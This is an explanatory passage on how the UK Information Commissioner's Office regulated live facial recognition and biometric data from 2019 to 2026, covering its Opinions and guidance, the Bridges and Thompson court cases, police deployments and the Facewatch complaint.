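# The UK Information Commissioner's Office on facial recognition and biometrics, 2019–2024

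## What does UK law require of a system that recognises people by their faces or fingerprints?

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) was the United Kingdom's data protection regulator until 30 September 2026, when a new body, the Information Commission, took over its work. It supervised how companies, public authorities and police forces used information about people, and it could fine them or order them to stop. Between 2019 and 2024 it dealt repeatedly with systems that recognise people by their faces, fingerprints or other bodily traits. Parliament had passed no statute on facial recognition, so the ICO applied the general law in the Data Protection Act 2018 and the UK GDPR, the version of the European Union's data protection regulation that Britain kept after Brexit. The most disputed use was live facial recognition (LFR), which scans every face that passes a camera and compares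 it in real time with a watchlist, the set of face images the system searches for.

The law gave the ICO's powers to one person, the Information Commissioner. Elizabeth Denham held the post from 2016 to 2021 and issued both of the ICO's formal Opinions on LFR. John Edwards succeeded her in January 2022. He resigned in June 2026 after an investigation into his personal conduct, according to Civil Service World's *John Edwards resigns as information commissioner after investigation finds 'case to answer'* (2026).

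### The regulator's instruments

The ICO's instruments differ greatly in force. The mildest is a public warning that a practice looks dangerous. Guidance explains how the ICO interprets the law for a whole class of users. A Commissioner's Opinion does this more formally, usually for one use of data, and guides enforcement but is not binding. In a reprimand, the ICO records publicly that a named organisation has broken the law, without taking further action. An enforcement notice is a binding order to take or stop a specified action, and an organisation that ignores one risks a fine. Fines can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

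Organisations can appeal against notices and fines, and an appeal can take years. In 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches over images gathered from the internet, and ordered it to delete data about people in the UK. Burt (2026) reported in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company was still fighting the case in October 2026. Clearview argued that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that the deletion order could end its business.

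Five documents carry most of what the ICO decided about biometrics in these years:

- **31 October 2019:** a Commissioner's Opinion on police use of LFR in public places.
- **18 June 2021:** a Commissioner's Opinion on the use of LFR in public places by other organisations.
- **October 2022:** a public warning against emotion analysis, the practice of inferring a person's feelings from signals such as facial movement, gaze or heartbeat.
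- **23 February 2024:** guidance on biometric recognition, after a draft in August 2023.
- **February 2024:** enforcement notices telling Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, and its partners to stop scanning employees' faces and fingerprints to record attendance.

The 2024 guidance came late among the five documents, but it is the only one that explains the technology and the general law starting from the basics.

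### From a face to an alert

In that guidance, the ICO (2024) breaks biometric recognition into stages. First, a camera, scanner or microphone captures a bodily or behavioural trait as a sample, such as a photograph, fingerprint image or voice clip. Software then extracts features from the sample, which summarise what makes the face or finger distinctive, usually as a string of numbers. When an organisation stores these numbers for later reference, they become a biometric template. Creating a template and linking it to a person is called enrolment.

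When somebody later stands in front of the sensor, the software takes a fresh sample, extracts its features and compares them with the stored ones. Unlike a password check, this comparison can only estimate how similar the two sets of features are, because two captures of one face always differ as the light changes and people age. The threshold is the level of similarity at which the system declares a match.

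The same biometric recognition technology can be used for identification or verification. Identification compares one face with many stored references to look for a match (one-to-many, or 1:N), as live facial recognition (LFR) does. Verification compares one face with a single reference to check a claim of identity (one-to-one, or 1:1), as a passport eGate does. Biometric classification is a different activity that infers something about a person, such as age, sex or mood, and need not establish who the person is.

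Suppose 20,000 people walk past an LFR camera and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The system finds 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. When the operator sets a stricter threshold, the system finds only 6 of the 10 but wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 of the others.

| | Lower threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Watchlist members found | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Other people wrongly flagged | about 20 | about 2 |
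| Total alerts | about 28 | about 8 |
| Share of alerts that are false | about 71% | about 25% |

At the lower setting, most alerts flag the wrong person, even though the system correctly ignores at least 999 in every 1,000 people who are not on the list. These people outnumber those on the list by about 2,000 to 1, so even a tiny error rate produces more false alerts than true ones. The stricter setting wrongly flags about 18 fewer people but misses 2 more wanted people. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens to someone after an alert, so it can't be judged from the software alone.

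A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts. If, still with invented figures, the software errs once in a million comparisons, a passer-by checked against a list of 1,000 images has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a false alert. A crowd of 20,000 would then produce about 20 false alerts, or about 40 if the list were twice as long. This is why the ICO advises organisations to keep any reference database as small as possible.

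### When a face becomes protected data

A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, but it is not biometric data on its own. Under Article 4(14) of the UK GDPR, information is biometric data only if it relates to someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, results from "specific technical processing", and allows or confirms the person's unique identification. The ICO gives the example of a recorded staff meeting. The employer may well recognise a voice on the recording, which makes it personal data but not biometric data. If the employer then uses software to enrol each speaker's voice and attribute remarks to them, it is handling biometric data at every stage.

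Data counts as biometric if it can identify someone. It becomes special category data, the more strictly protected class in Article 9, when an organisation uses it for the purpose of uniquely identifying someone. The ICO takes "unique identification" from the Court of Appeal's 2020 judgment in *Bridges*, a case about South Wales Police, and interprets it as accurately singling a person out. This does not require a name, or even a match, since the system has already created and compared biometric data to look for one. The ICO adds that the protection begins when the organisation collects the biometric data, before any comparison.

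The law still applies when an LFR system deletes the faces of unlisted people almost at once, a feature that vendors and users often point out. "Processing" covers any action with personal data, including collecting and deleting it, and the ICO applies the rules even to data that exists for a fraction of a second. Deletion helps the organisation at a later stage, as evidence that it keeps no more data than it needs. In the invented example, the operator therefore processes special category data about all 20,000 people, of whom 19,990 have nothing to do with its purpose.

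The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data and is legally responsible for that use. To run a biometric recognition system, it needs both a lawful basis under Article 6 and a condition under Article 9. The 2024 guidance lists six lawful bases: consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interests, public task and legitimate interests. The last requires weighing the controller's aim against the rights of the people affected. Article 9 has ten conditions, and the one a controller relies on need not correspond to its lawful basis. A controller that cannot meet any of these conditions must not use the system, even if it has a lawful basis.

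Few of the ten conditions suit biometric recognition. The ICO discusses explicit consent, research and substantial public interest. Substantial public interest includes preventing or detecting unlawful acts where asking for consent would defeat the purpose. Anyone relying on that crime condition must have a policy document from the start and make a specific case for the public benefit. Under any condition except consent, the controller must also show that the processing is necessary, which the ICO takes to mean more than useful but not absolutely essential. The research condition can cover a company that trains and tests its own face-matching software on a varied set of people to reduce bias.

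Before starting, the controller will nearly always have to write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which sets out the risks and safeguards. The law requires one for large-scale use of special category data and for large-scale systematic monitoring of public places, and the ICO observes that most biometric recognition involves one or the other. The controller also needs to establish the supplier's legal role. A supplier that handles the data only on the controller's written instructions is a processor, but if it uses the data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller with the same duties.

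When police forces process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime, Part 3 of the 2018 Act applies instead of the UK GDPR. A force using biometric data without consent must then show that the use is "strictly necessary", which is a higher test. Which rules apply depends on both the purpose and the type of body. A shop that scans for suspected thieves remains under the UK GDPR, as does a police force that uses fingerprints to admit staff to its canteen. The government plans a dedicated statute for law enforcement and other public bodies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026).

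### What the ICO asked of organisations in 2024

The guidance covers biometric recognition outside policing and the security services. It does not cover classification. The ICO uses "must" for legal requirements, "should" for what it expects organisations to do, and "could" for options. An organisation that does not follow a "should" has to be able to show that its own approach complies with the law.

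Explicit consent is the condition the ICO prefers. The person has to agree in a clear spoken or written statement. A controller cannot infer explicit consent from behaviour, and walking into a camera's view is not consent of any kind. People must be free to refuse, or to withdraw later, without suffering for it, so they need a real alternative. The ICO gives the example of a gym chain that wants to replace swipe cards with facial recognition so that members get in faster. No other Article 9 condition covers convenience, so the gym needs explicit consent, and it offers a PIN to members who do not want a face scan.

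Employers have more difficulty relying on consent, since staff may fear the consequences of saying no. The ICO accepts that consent can still be valid at work, for instance when an employee can freely choose between a password and a face scan on a work laptop. The lack of a genuine alternative was a central issue in the Serco Leisure case.

In another of the ICO's examples, a firm installs a thumb scanner on a room where it stores hazardous chemicals, because employees have been sharing their PINs with unauthorised people. The firm cannot offer a PIN as the alternative to the scanner, since PINs have already failed, and without an alternative there is no valid consent. The ICO writes that the firm needs a lawful basis and an Article 9 condition, but names neither. Elsewhere it suggests that biometrics may be justified for a sensitive area but not for the whole building. An employer with a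 real safety reason therefore has to search the list of public interest conditions for one that fits.

The ICO says a system does not have to be right every time, but it must be accurate enough for its purpose. Organisations should choose a match threshold that suits their circumstances rather than rely on the default. They should also monitor false matches and missed ones, and label results in their records as statistical estimates. False rejections can do serious harm, and the ICO gives the example of gig workers who lose income when an app fails to recognise them. It refers buyers to the error rates that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes, but cautions that the tests are done in laboratories and are not a form of accreditation.

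Discrimination can arise from a system's error rates or its equipment. Fingerprint recognition works less well for adults over 70, whose prints are fainter, and for children under 12, whose prints change quickly. If a disabled person cannot open a door controlled by the system and has no other way in, using the system is unlawful. Controllers must prevent discrimination but only "should" test for bias, though a controller that skipped the test would struggle to prove it had met the duty.

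### From the draft to the final text

In its August 2023 draft, the ICO said explicit consent was "likely to be the only valid condition" in most cases. It softened this in the final version, saying consent was likely to be "the most appropriate condition" in many cases. The law had not changed, and even the draft listed crime prevention and research as alternatives, but an organisation relying on one of those is no longer presumed to have probably got the law wrong. The ICO also states in the final version that consent will not work for systematic monitoring of public spaces. Under the draft's wording, most LFR users would have had to seek consent they could never obtain.

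Other passages became stricter. In the draft, organisations "should" ask at the planning stage whether biometric data was a targeted and effective way to meet their needs. In the final guidance, they "must" ask whether it is necessary and what less intrusive methods they have considered. The summary also changed from "should" to "must" on doing a DPIA, though the detailed text of both versions requires one only where there is high risk.

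The consultation drew 37 responses, about two-thirds of them from organisations in the supply chain for biometric technology and the rest from civil society. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2023), a research and campaign group in Washington, wanted much more than the ICO gave: a ban on LFR and on "soft biometrics" such as emotion analysis, rules on police access to private companies' systems, and baseline security standards with a model risk assessment. Its point about police access is strong, because guidance that doesn't cover policing offers little help when a shop passes its matches to the police, but the ICO still left policing out. Guidance explains existing law, so it could not have imposed a ban, and EPIC itself asked for legislation alongside the guidance. The final text did add security advice on templates that are hard to reverse and that an organisation can cancel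 and reissue after a breach.

Business lawyers were happier with the text. Slaughter and May (2024), a London law firm, judged that it had changed significantly for the better and reflected a better understanding of how these systems work in practice.

The ICO's *Biometric Recognition Guidance* (2024), an impact assessment published with the final guidance, acknowledges that the ICO had so far provided little guidance on biometric recognition beyond its two Opinions and a passage in its general advice on special category data. A study cited in the assessment had found biometric technology in 75% of England's secondary schools. The ICO considered writing separate guidance for each sector but rejected the idea, largely because of cost and feasibility. After respondents objected to its £40 estimate of the cost of reading the guidance, it raised the figure to £115 for a small organisation and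 £1,153 for a larger one, assuming that a larger one would read it ten times. The ICO expected the benefits to outweigh such costs, but this was a judgement, because it could not count the organisations affected or put a price on the harm avoided.

### What the 2025 Act changed

The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on 19 June 2025. Most of its remaining data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). A duty on organisations to have a complaints procedure was due to follow in June.

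The Data (Use and Access) Act abolished the office of Information Commissioner. Since 30 September 2026 a board has collectively held the powers that Denham and Edwards each held alone. The culture department's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (DCMS, 2026) states that the regulator's role, responsibilities and powers did not change in the handover, and *The Information Commission* (ICO, 2025) explains that references to the Commissioner in UK law now mean the Commission. The *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* (2025) also describes a new strategic framework for the regulator's duties. In late November 2026 the Commission had seven non-executive members and an interim chief executive, and an independent review of its culture and governance had just begun, as DCMS announced in *Independent review of culture at the Information Commission launched*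 (2026).

The biometric guidance has changed less than the body that issued it. In July 2026 the ICO's *Biometric recognition* page still carried the 2024 explanation, with a notice that the text was under review because of the Act. One sentence had been removed from the guidance, the ICO's 2024 promise to publish separate guidance on classification by the end of that year. The ICO's *About this guidance* page now states only that the guidance does not cover classification.

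On 5 February 2026, the Act added a seventh lawful basis to the six available under Article 6 in 2024, as Parker (2026) explains in *New and updated UK guidance on recognised legitimate interest*. The new basis, "recognised legitimate interest", covers a short list of public purposes, including preventing crime, and the controller does not have to carry out the balancing test that ordinary legitimate interests require. A shop that scans faces to catch thieves may therefore find it easier to establish an Article 6 basis than in 2024. It must still show that the scanning is necessary and meet an Article 9 condition, which the new basis does not supply.

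## When did the ICO say that police may scan crowds?

Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 requires police forces that scan crowds for suspects to show that the scanning is "strictly necessary". Two forces were already running live trials when Part 3 took effect in May 2018, but nobody had worked out how that test applied to cameras in a busy street. On 31 October 2019, in the first Commissioner's Opinion under the Act, Denham concluded that police could most easily justify live facial recognition if they used it briefly, with supporting intelligence, to target serious crime in a particular place. They also had to explain why nothing less intrusive would work. She did not specify which offences, watchlist sizes or error rates would make scanning unlawful.

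### What the ICO saw in London and Cardiff

The Metropolitan Police (the Met) first used LFR at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2016, and South Wales Police followed at the Champions League final in June 2017. By October 2019 the Met had run ten trials and South Wales Police more than 50. Both forces called them trials, but officers stopped and arrested real people. The ICO opened an investigation in May 2018 and sent staff to watch four deployments, for which the ICO (2019) gave these figures:

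| Deployment | Force | People on watchlist | Alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westfield shopping centre, 26 July 2018 | Met | 306 | 1 | 0 |
| Westminster, 17 December 2018 | Met | 2,226 | 5 | 2 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | Met | 2,500 | 10 | 2 |
| Cardiff, 23 February 2019 | South Wales | 830 | 12 | 3 |

In total, there were 28 alerts and seven arrests. An alert that led to no arrest may have been a false match or a correct one that officers decided not to act on, so the table doesn't show the error rate.

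The Met commissioned two academics to study its facial recognition trials, and they followed six of the ten for the *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019). Only eight of the system's 42 matches were correct, a failure rate of 81%, as Thompson (2019) reported in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*. The researchers urged the force to stop testing, and the Met attacked their findings. The sample is small, but a high share of false alerts is expected when so few passers-by are on the watchlist.

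The ICO paid closer attention to how each force chose its location and watchlist. In Romford, the Met searched for people wanted for violent offences. It had recorded 37 offences with injury there in about four weeks, which put the area among its ten worst for such crime. In Cardiff, South Wales Police searched for all 830 people on its wanted list, including those suspected of minor offences. It picked the day of a Six Nations rugby match because the city would be busy, and had no other reason to think those people would be there. The force argued that a larger list gave it a better chance of finding someone and better value for money. The ICO thought the Met had made the stronger case for necessity, even though Romford's watchlist was three times as long as Cardiff's.

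Both forces did worse at informing the public. The Met used an unmarked van in Westminster, and in Romford people leaving the station passed the camera before they could see the sign. South Wales Police put up small signs that blended in with shop advertising. But South Wales Police deleted all its match records at the end of the day, while the Met kept even false matches for 30 days.

Neither force had dealt properly with bias. South Wales Police recorded "no anticipated differential impact" on any protected group, reasoning that software which measures faces takes no account of race or sex. The Met's operational plan did not mention the Equality Act. The ICO cited a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru in which three commercial systems misclassified the sex of up to 1% of lighter-skinned men but 35% of darker-skinned women. Those systems classified faces rather than matching them with a watchlist,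 and the ICO did not suggest that either force used them. The study was a good reason to test police software for bias, but it did not measure bias in that software.

The ICO took no action against either force. The High Court had ruled in September 2019 that South Wales Police's use of LFR was lawful, and the ICO accepted that the ruling also covered the Met's approach. Instead, Denham used the Opinion to advise every force that might adopt LFR.

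### The argument of the 2019 Opinion

In the ICO's *The use of live facial recognition technology by law enforcement* (2019), Denham first considers people who are not on a watchlist. Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 classes biometric identification as "sensitive processing", its equivalent of using special category data. This covers every face the software analyses, including those it deletes immediately, so a force must justify scanning the whole crowd, not just the few people its officers stop.

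Since consent is unrealistic on a street, the force must show strict necessity, and it also needs three other things:

- a basis in law that is clear enough for people to foresee how police will use their data, for which the common-law power to prevent and detect crime can serve;
- one of the conditions in Schedule 8 to the Act;
- a policy document explaining how it complies with the data protection principles and how long it keeps the data.

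To show strict necessity, the force has to weigh the intrusion against the aim and consider whether another method would be enough. To illustrate this, Denham compares searching a specific area for a known terrorist suspect or violent criminal with deploying cameras widely to identify known shoplifters. Each passer-by loses the same amount of privacy in both cases, but the first search prevents more harm and is more likely to succeed.

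She says only that targeted use against serious crime "may" meet the test, and that indiscriminate scanning for a few minor suspects is "much less likely" to. Some minor offences are part of organised crime, so a force could in principle justify a search for shoplifters. The case for searching for a missing person depends on how vulnerable the person is and on intelligence about where and when they might be found.

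The ICO expects a force to complete or update its data protection impact assessment before every deployment, including trials. The assessment should explain why less intrusive options will not work, how likely the deployment is to achieve its aim, and what the force has done about false matches and bias. If the force cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the ICO before it starts.

Each image on a watchlist must also pass the strict necessity test. Denham was doubtful about including people wanted for non-serious offences, and about using long lists of people whom police had no reason to expect nearby. She also warned against using pictures of uncertain origin, such as those from social media.

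Her sharpest complaint concerned custody images, the photographs police take of people they arrest. Nearly all watchlist pictures were custody images, and many showed people who had not been charged or convicted. Police had no systematic way of removing images they should have deleted, so people had to ask for their removal. The investigation report cites a 2017 review in which the largest of eight forces held 7.8 million images. A minister told MPs in 2019 that sorting out the records on the national database by hand would take many thousands of hours. The ICO did not accept this as an excuse, because a force that uses an image without a lawful basis for keeping it breaks the law, even if its computer systems make deletion difficult.

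Denham also wanted better evidence that LFR works. She thought police should show a benefit to the public, such as finding and convicting a serious offender, and that neither the number of arrests nor the ratio of true to false matches would be enough. She also wanted them to set a baseline for false matches in the DPIA. After more than 50 deployments, South Wales Police had still not said what it would count as effective or when its pilot might end.

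The Opinion is weak on bias. It rests on "the assumption that the police have fully addressed any bias", although the investigation report, published the same day, showed that they had not. Denham advised forces to complete an equality impact assessment, but she did not say whether a force that had never tested its software for bias could meet the strict necessity test.

### *Bridges v South Wales Police*

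Edward Bridges brought the case that the High Court decided in September 2019, challenging two deployments in Cardiff, one on Queen Street in December 2017 and one at the Motorpoint Arena in March 2018. The Information Commissioner intervened to help the court on data protection. In her view, South Wales Police had not shown why it had ruled out less intrusive methods, had not targeted its cameras, and had not tied the locations to a specific cause or reasonable suspicion.

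The judges disagreed. They found that both deployments met the strict necessity test because the force had used LFR for a limited time in a small area, to find wanted people, some of whom might have been there. They also approved of the broad watchlist. They wrote that including everyone with a warrant out for their arrest could benefit the public considerably "without any impact on the Claimant".

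The ICO accepted the High Court's ruling on one police force but denied that it was a "blanket authorisation". In its Opinion, the ICO urged forces to go beyond the court's standards, which was awkward because the court had only just set them.

Bridges appealed on five grounds. The order in the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020) allowed three of them and dismissed two:

| Ground | What Bridges argued | Result |
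|---|---|---|
| 1 | The interference with his privacy was not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires | Succeeded |
| 2 | The interference was disproportionate | Failed |
| 3 | The force's DPIA did not comply with the 2018 Act | Succeeded |
| 4 | The High Court should have ruled on whether the force's policy document was adequate | Failed |
| 5 | The force had not met the public sector equality duty | Succeeded |

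The first ground concerned how much discretion the force had left to individual officers. In a later case, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, the High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) summarised the defects as a "who" question and a "where" question. South Wales Police could put on a watchlist any "other persons where intelligence is required", which could mean almost anyone, and it had no criteria for choosing locations. The DPIA failed largely because it had not addressed these gaps. On equality, the force had never checked whether its software was biased by race or sex. The court did approve of the automatic and almost instant deletion of unmatched faces, which it called crucial.

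The second ground matters most for the ICO's reasoning. The Court of Appeal held that the effect on Bridges, who was not on the watchlist and was not stopped, was negligible, and that scanning many other people did not give that effect more weight. Denham's Opinion, by contrast, relies heavily on the number of innocent people scanned to find one minor suspect. However, the ruling concerned Article 8 and one man's claim. Bridges did not appeal against the High Court's finding on strict necessity under Part 3, so that court's view of the two deployments stood, and the appeal judges did not test the ICO's stricter reading.

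South Wales Police did not appeal further. In *Court of Appeal gives important judgment concerning the use of facial recognition*, 5 Essex, the force's barristers' chambers, treated the judgment as a guide to the changes the force had to make before it could continue using facial recognition. The ICO (2020) welcomed the decision as a useful step and said that public trust required a clear legal framework.

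### Force policies instead of a national code

Denham asked the government in 2019 for a statutory and binding code of practice "at the earliest opportunity". Without one, she expected each force to decide for itself what was necessary, as the Met and South Wales Police already had. The Met moved from trials to routine use in January 2020. The ICO said the force had taken its advice into account, and repeated the call for a code. The government did not introduce one, and the Court of Appeal reduced the legal pressure to do so by accepting that a force's own published policy could supply the missing rules.

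The next big test of such a policy arose after the Met's system misidentified Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, near London Bridge on 23 February 2024. It matched him with his brother, who was on bail for a suspected violent offence. Officers doubted the match but questioned him, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. According to Big Brother Watch's *Met Police face major legal challenge over use of live facial recognition*, they held him for almost 30 minutes although he showed them several identity documents. He and Silkie Carlo, who runs that campaign group, sued the Met. The Met rewrote its policy in September 2024 and paid Thompson a settlement over the old one, so the court considered only the new version.

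Under that policy, the Met may use LFR in three situations: in hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect events and important sites, and where intelligence places a wanted person at a location. To find crime hotspots, it divides London into hexagons 400 metres across. A hexagon qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime there is rising, is in the top quarter for the local command area. Other rules limit who can go on a watchlist, and a senior officer must decide that each deployment is proportionate.

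On 21 April 2026 Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim. They found that the policy answered the "who" and "where" questions on which South Wales Police had lost, and did not leave decisions to the whim of individual officers. The claimants had objected that police could also use "operational experience" to identify a hotspot. The judges took this to mean the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge, which the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) calls "a far cry" from one officer's hunch.

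The judges did not decide the ICO's main question, whether scanning was necessary or proportionate, because the claimants argued only that the policy was too vague. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, adds that the claimants barely pressed the discrimination argument and that the court refused to speculate about permanent cameras. The hotspot rule is also looser than Denham's examples. It is relative, so about a quarter of the hexagons in every command area qualify on crime rate alone, however safe the area. Police also need no intelligence that a particular suspect will be there. Both claimants planned to appeal.

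In its AI and biometrics strategy of June 2025, the ICO promised to audit police forces that use facial recognition and to publish guidance for them. Its first audit, published that August, covered South Wales Police and Gwent Police. The ICO reported a high level of assurance that their procedures complied with data protection law, a much better result than South Wales Police had received in 2019.

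Testing for bias improved too, with mixed results. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory examined the live software that the Met and South Wales Police used. It found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups at the stricter settings, but more false matches for Black people at looser ones, so fairness depends partly on the setting a force chooses. In December 2025 the Home Office disclosed that a different tool, which searches stored police images after a crime, wrongly matched Black and Asian people more often than white people. The ICO asked for an urgent explanation. In November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced a replacement for that tool that forces could start using in 2027, and described it as highly accurate and free of bias.

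### Permanent cameras and a promised law

Police have expanded their use of live facial recognition (LFR) beyond occasional van deployments. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met tested static cameras on lampposts and other street furniture in Croydon, south London. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. The Met then announced dozens of static cameras for the West End and Soho, and Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) cites press reports that permanent scanning on Oxford Street would begin in December. The government has also spent £11 million to triple the number of LFR vans in England and Wales.

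The police defend the technology by pointing to its results. Those arrested in Croydon included suspects wanted for rape and kidnap, and the Met reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the year before, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, said policing would fail if it could not use technology to keep pace with criminals (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). Supporters also say that a human officer always makes the final decision.

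Judged by the 2019 Opinion, some of this evidence is stronger than the rest. One Croydon arrest led to a two-year prison sentence for a registered sex offender, which is close to the kind of benefit Denham asked police to show. The total of 173 arrests would not have satisfied her on its own. The fall in crime is more relevant, but a comparison with the previous year cannot separate the effect of the cameras from that of other changes in Croydon.

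Campaigners object to the scale of the scanning and to the lack of a specific law. Foot (2026) reported in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* that Akiko Hart, director of the civil liberties group Liberty, wants the Met to pause the scanning until Parliament has passed such a law. Carlo goes further in Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, arguing that police should reserve the technology for the most serious cases and that it treats the public as "a nation of suspects". Officers interrogated Shaun Thompson despite their doubts, so the human check that supporters rely on is an imperfect safeguard, although his case cannot show how often such mistakes happen.

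The government consulted on a legal framework from December 2025 to February 2026 and responded on 4 November. The Home Office promised a law requiring police use to be intelligence-led and proportionate, independent testing for bias, and the statutory code that Denham had wanted. A new watchdog could seek an injunction against a force that broke the rules. The Home Office also intends it to take over the functions of existing oversight roles.

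The planned test may be easier to pass than Denham's. Police would be able to use LFR when officers believe that wanted people "could be present" in an area, whereas her example was specific intelligence that suspects were likely to be at a particular place and time. Almost any crowded street in a large city could contain a wanted person, so much depends on how the code defines necessity. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. In mid-November 2026 he was still waiting for the government to put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

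## What must a shop or other organisation show before it scans everyone who enters?

Before a shop, museum or other organisation outside law enforcement scans everyone who enters, it must be able to show that the scanning is fair, necessary and proportionate. Denham set out this requirement in the ICO's *The use of live facial recognition technology in public places* (2021), her second Opinion on live facial recognition (LFR). She neither banned nor endorsed the technology, but concluded that an organisation faces "a high bar" if it scans everyone in a public place, including private premises such as shops. These organisations come under the UK GDPR, so they do not have to meet the "strictly necessary" test that binds the police.

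### What the ICO found in 14 examples

Denham based the Opinion of 18 June 2021 on 14 examples of live facial recognition (LFR) that organisations had used or planned. The ICO had completed six investigations and reviewed nine data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), with one case in both groups. Eleven involved surveillance, in places such as shops, transport hubs, museums and conference centres. The ICO also saw plans to target advertising, measure airport queues and match visitors to their souvenir photographs. Some projects never went live, but others ran for months or years, and the live systems may together have scanned millions of people.

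Many of the organisations had not explained clearly why they needed to scan everybody. Their signs and privacy notices were often inadequate, and some organisations told the public nothing. Some quoted a vendor's accuracy figures without understanding where they came from or whether they applied to their own premises. Others had not decided what staff should do after a match. The ICO was also concerned about companies that pooled their watchlists, because a person suspected by one company could then trigger alerts at another's premises.

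The ICO closed all six investigations with advice and no sanctions. All six organisations had stopped using live facial recognition, and those that had collected biometric data assured the ICO that they had deleted it. The ICO's reading of the law remained untested, because organisations cannot appeal against advice.

### The test, applied to a shop

Suppose the same few people keep stealing from a convenience shop. The owner wants a camera at the door that alerts staff when one of them comes in.

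The organisation must first have a specified, explicit and legitimate purpose. Stopping known thieves from stealing again would qualify. The organisation could not later use the same face data for an incompatible purpose, such as studying how customers shop.

The shop then needs a lawful basis. Some organisations in the ICO's examples tried to rely on consent, but walking through the door is not consent, and a shop that scans everyone cannot offer a real choice. Eight of the 14 organisations relied on legitimate interests for at least some of their processing, and a few had not identified any lawful basis. To rely on legitimate interests, the shop has to show that it has a genuine interest, that the scanning is necessary for that interest, and that customers' rights do not override it.

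Because the system handles special category data, the shop also needs a condition under Article 9. Substantial public interest was the only condition the ICO had seen organisations try to use for LFR. The 2018 Act divides it into 23 narrower conditions, and the obvious choice for the shop is "preventing or detecting unlawful acts". The owner has to explain why the scanning benefits the public and not only the shop. A list of suspected thieves is also criminal offence data, which has its own rules in Article 10, but the same condition will usually satisfy them.

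Necessity and proportionality are the hardest part. Denham built this part of the test from *Bank Mellat*, a 2013 Supreme Court case about sanctions on an Iranian bank. The court asked four questions to decide whether the state can justify interfering with a right. Denham used two of them to define necessity and two to define proportionality:

| Question in *Bank Mellat* | ICO's heading | What the shop has to answer |
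|---|---|---|
| Is the aim important enough? | Proportionality | How much theft does the shop suffer, and does it involve violence? |
| Does the measure help to achieve the aim? | Necessity | Can staff do anything useful when they receive an alert? |
| Would something less intrusive be enough? | Necessity | Why won't guards, ordinary CCTV or security tags work? |
| Is the overall balance fair? | Proportionality | Does the benefit justify scanning every customer and sometimes stopping the wrong one? |

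A shop need only show that its scanning is "reasonably necessary", whereas a police force has to explain why nothing less intrusive would work. The shop can reject an alternative that would leave it much less able to prevent theft, even if live facial recognition (LFR) is not the only method available. But Denham warned that LFR may be unnecessary if it works only slightly better than a less intrusive measure, and that saving money or improving efficiency is not enough to justify it.

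The owner has a reasonable case if the shop's records show the same people returning, if guards and tags have failed, and if the watchlist contains only those people. The case weakens as the list grows. Denham thought that lists of people suspected of minor offences, or of people the shop had no reason to expect nearby, were less likely to pass. Unless a legal exemption applies, the owner must also tell people that they are on the list. An ordinary CCTV sign at the entrance will probably not tell customers enough about the scanning.

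The owner also has to justify scanning customers whom nobody suspects. Denham still gave this a lot of weight after *Bridges*. Her range of possible aims runs from small savings and "petty crime" to major threats to public safety, and repeat shoplifting is near the lower end unless the thieves are violent. She did not say how much theft would justify the scanning, so two careful assessors could easily reach opposite answers about the same shop.

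Denham was more definite about advertising, where she thought an organisation would struggle to justify scanning passers-by to choose which advert to show them. Counting how many people walk past a billboard may be easier to justify, especially if the system does not use biometric data.

The public is also more willing to accept facial recognition by the police than by shops. In a Harris Interactive survey of more than 2,000 adults for the ICO in January 2019, 82% thought police use of LFR acceptable, but only 38% said the same of retailers, and 26% accepted retailers using facial profiles to make offers to customers. In a YouGov survey of more than 4,000 respondents for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, 63% approved of police using facial recognition in criminal investigations. Only 17% approved of supermarkets using it to check the age of people buying alcohol, and 7% of supermarkets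 using it to track shoppers and target products at them. Neither supermarket question concerned theft, which might have drawn more support. Even so, the law applies an easier necessity test to shops than to the police.

### The Facewatch investigation

The ICO soon had to apply the Opinion to Facewatch, a company that supplies LFR to shops. Its customers share a national watchlist, so a person reported by one shop can trigger an alert in another. In July 2022, Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO about Facewatch and one of its customers, the supermarket chain Southern Co-op. The group objected that shop staff could put people on the list without any finding that they had committed a crime. According to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a blog essay that draws on the complaint, staff could choose categories such as "urban explorer", and Facewatch shared reports with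 shops up to eight miles away in London and 46 miles in very rural areas.

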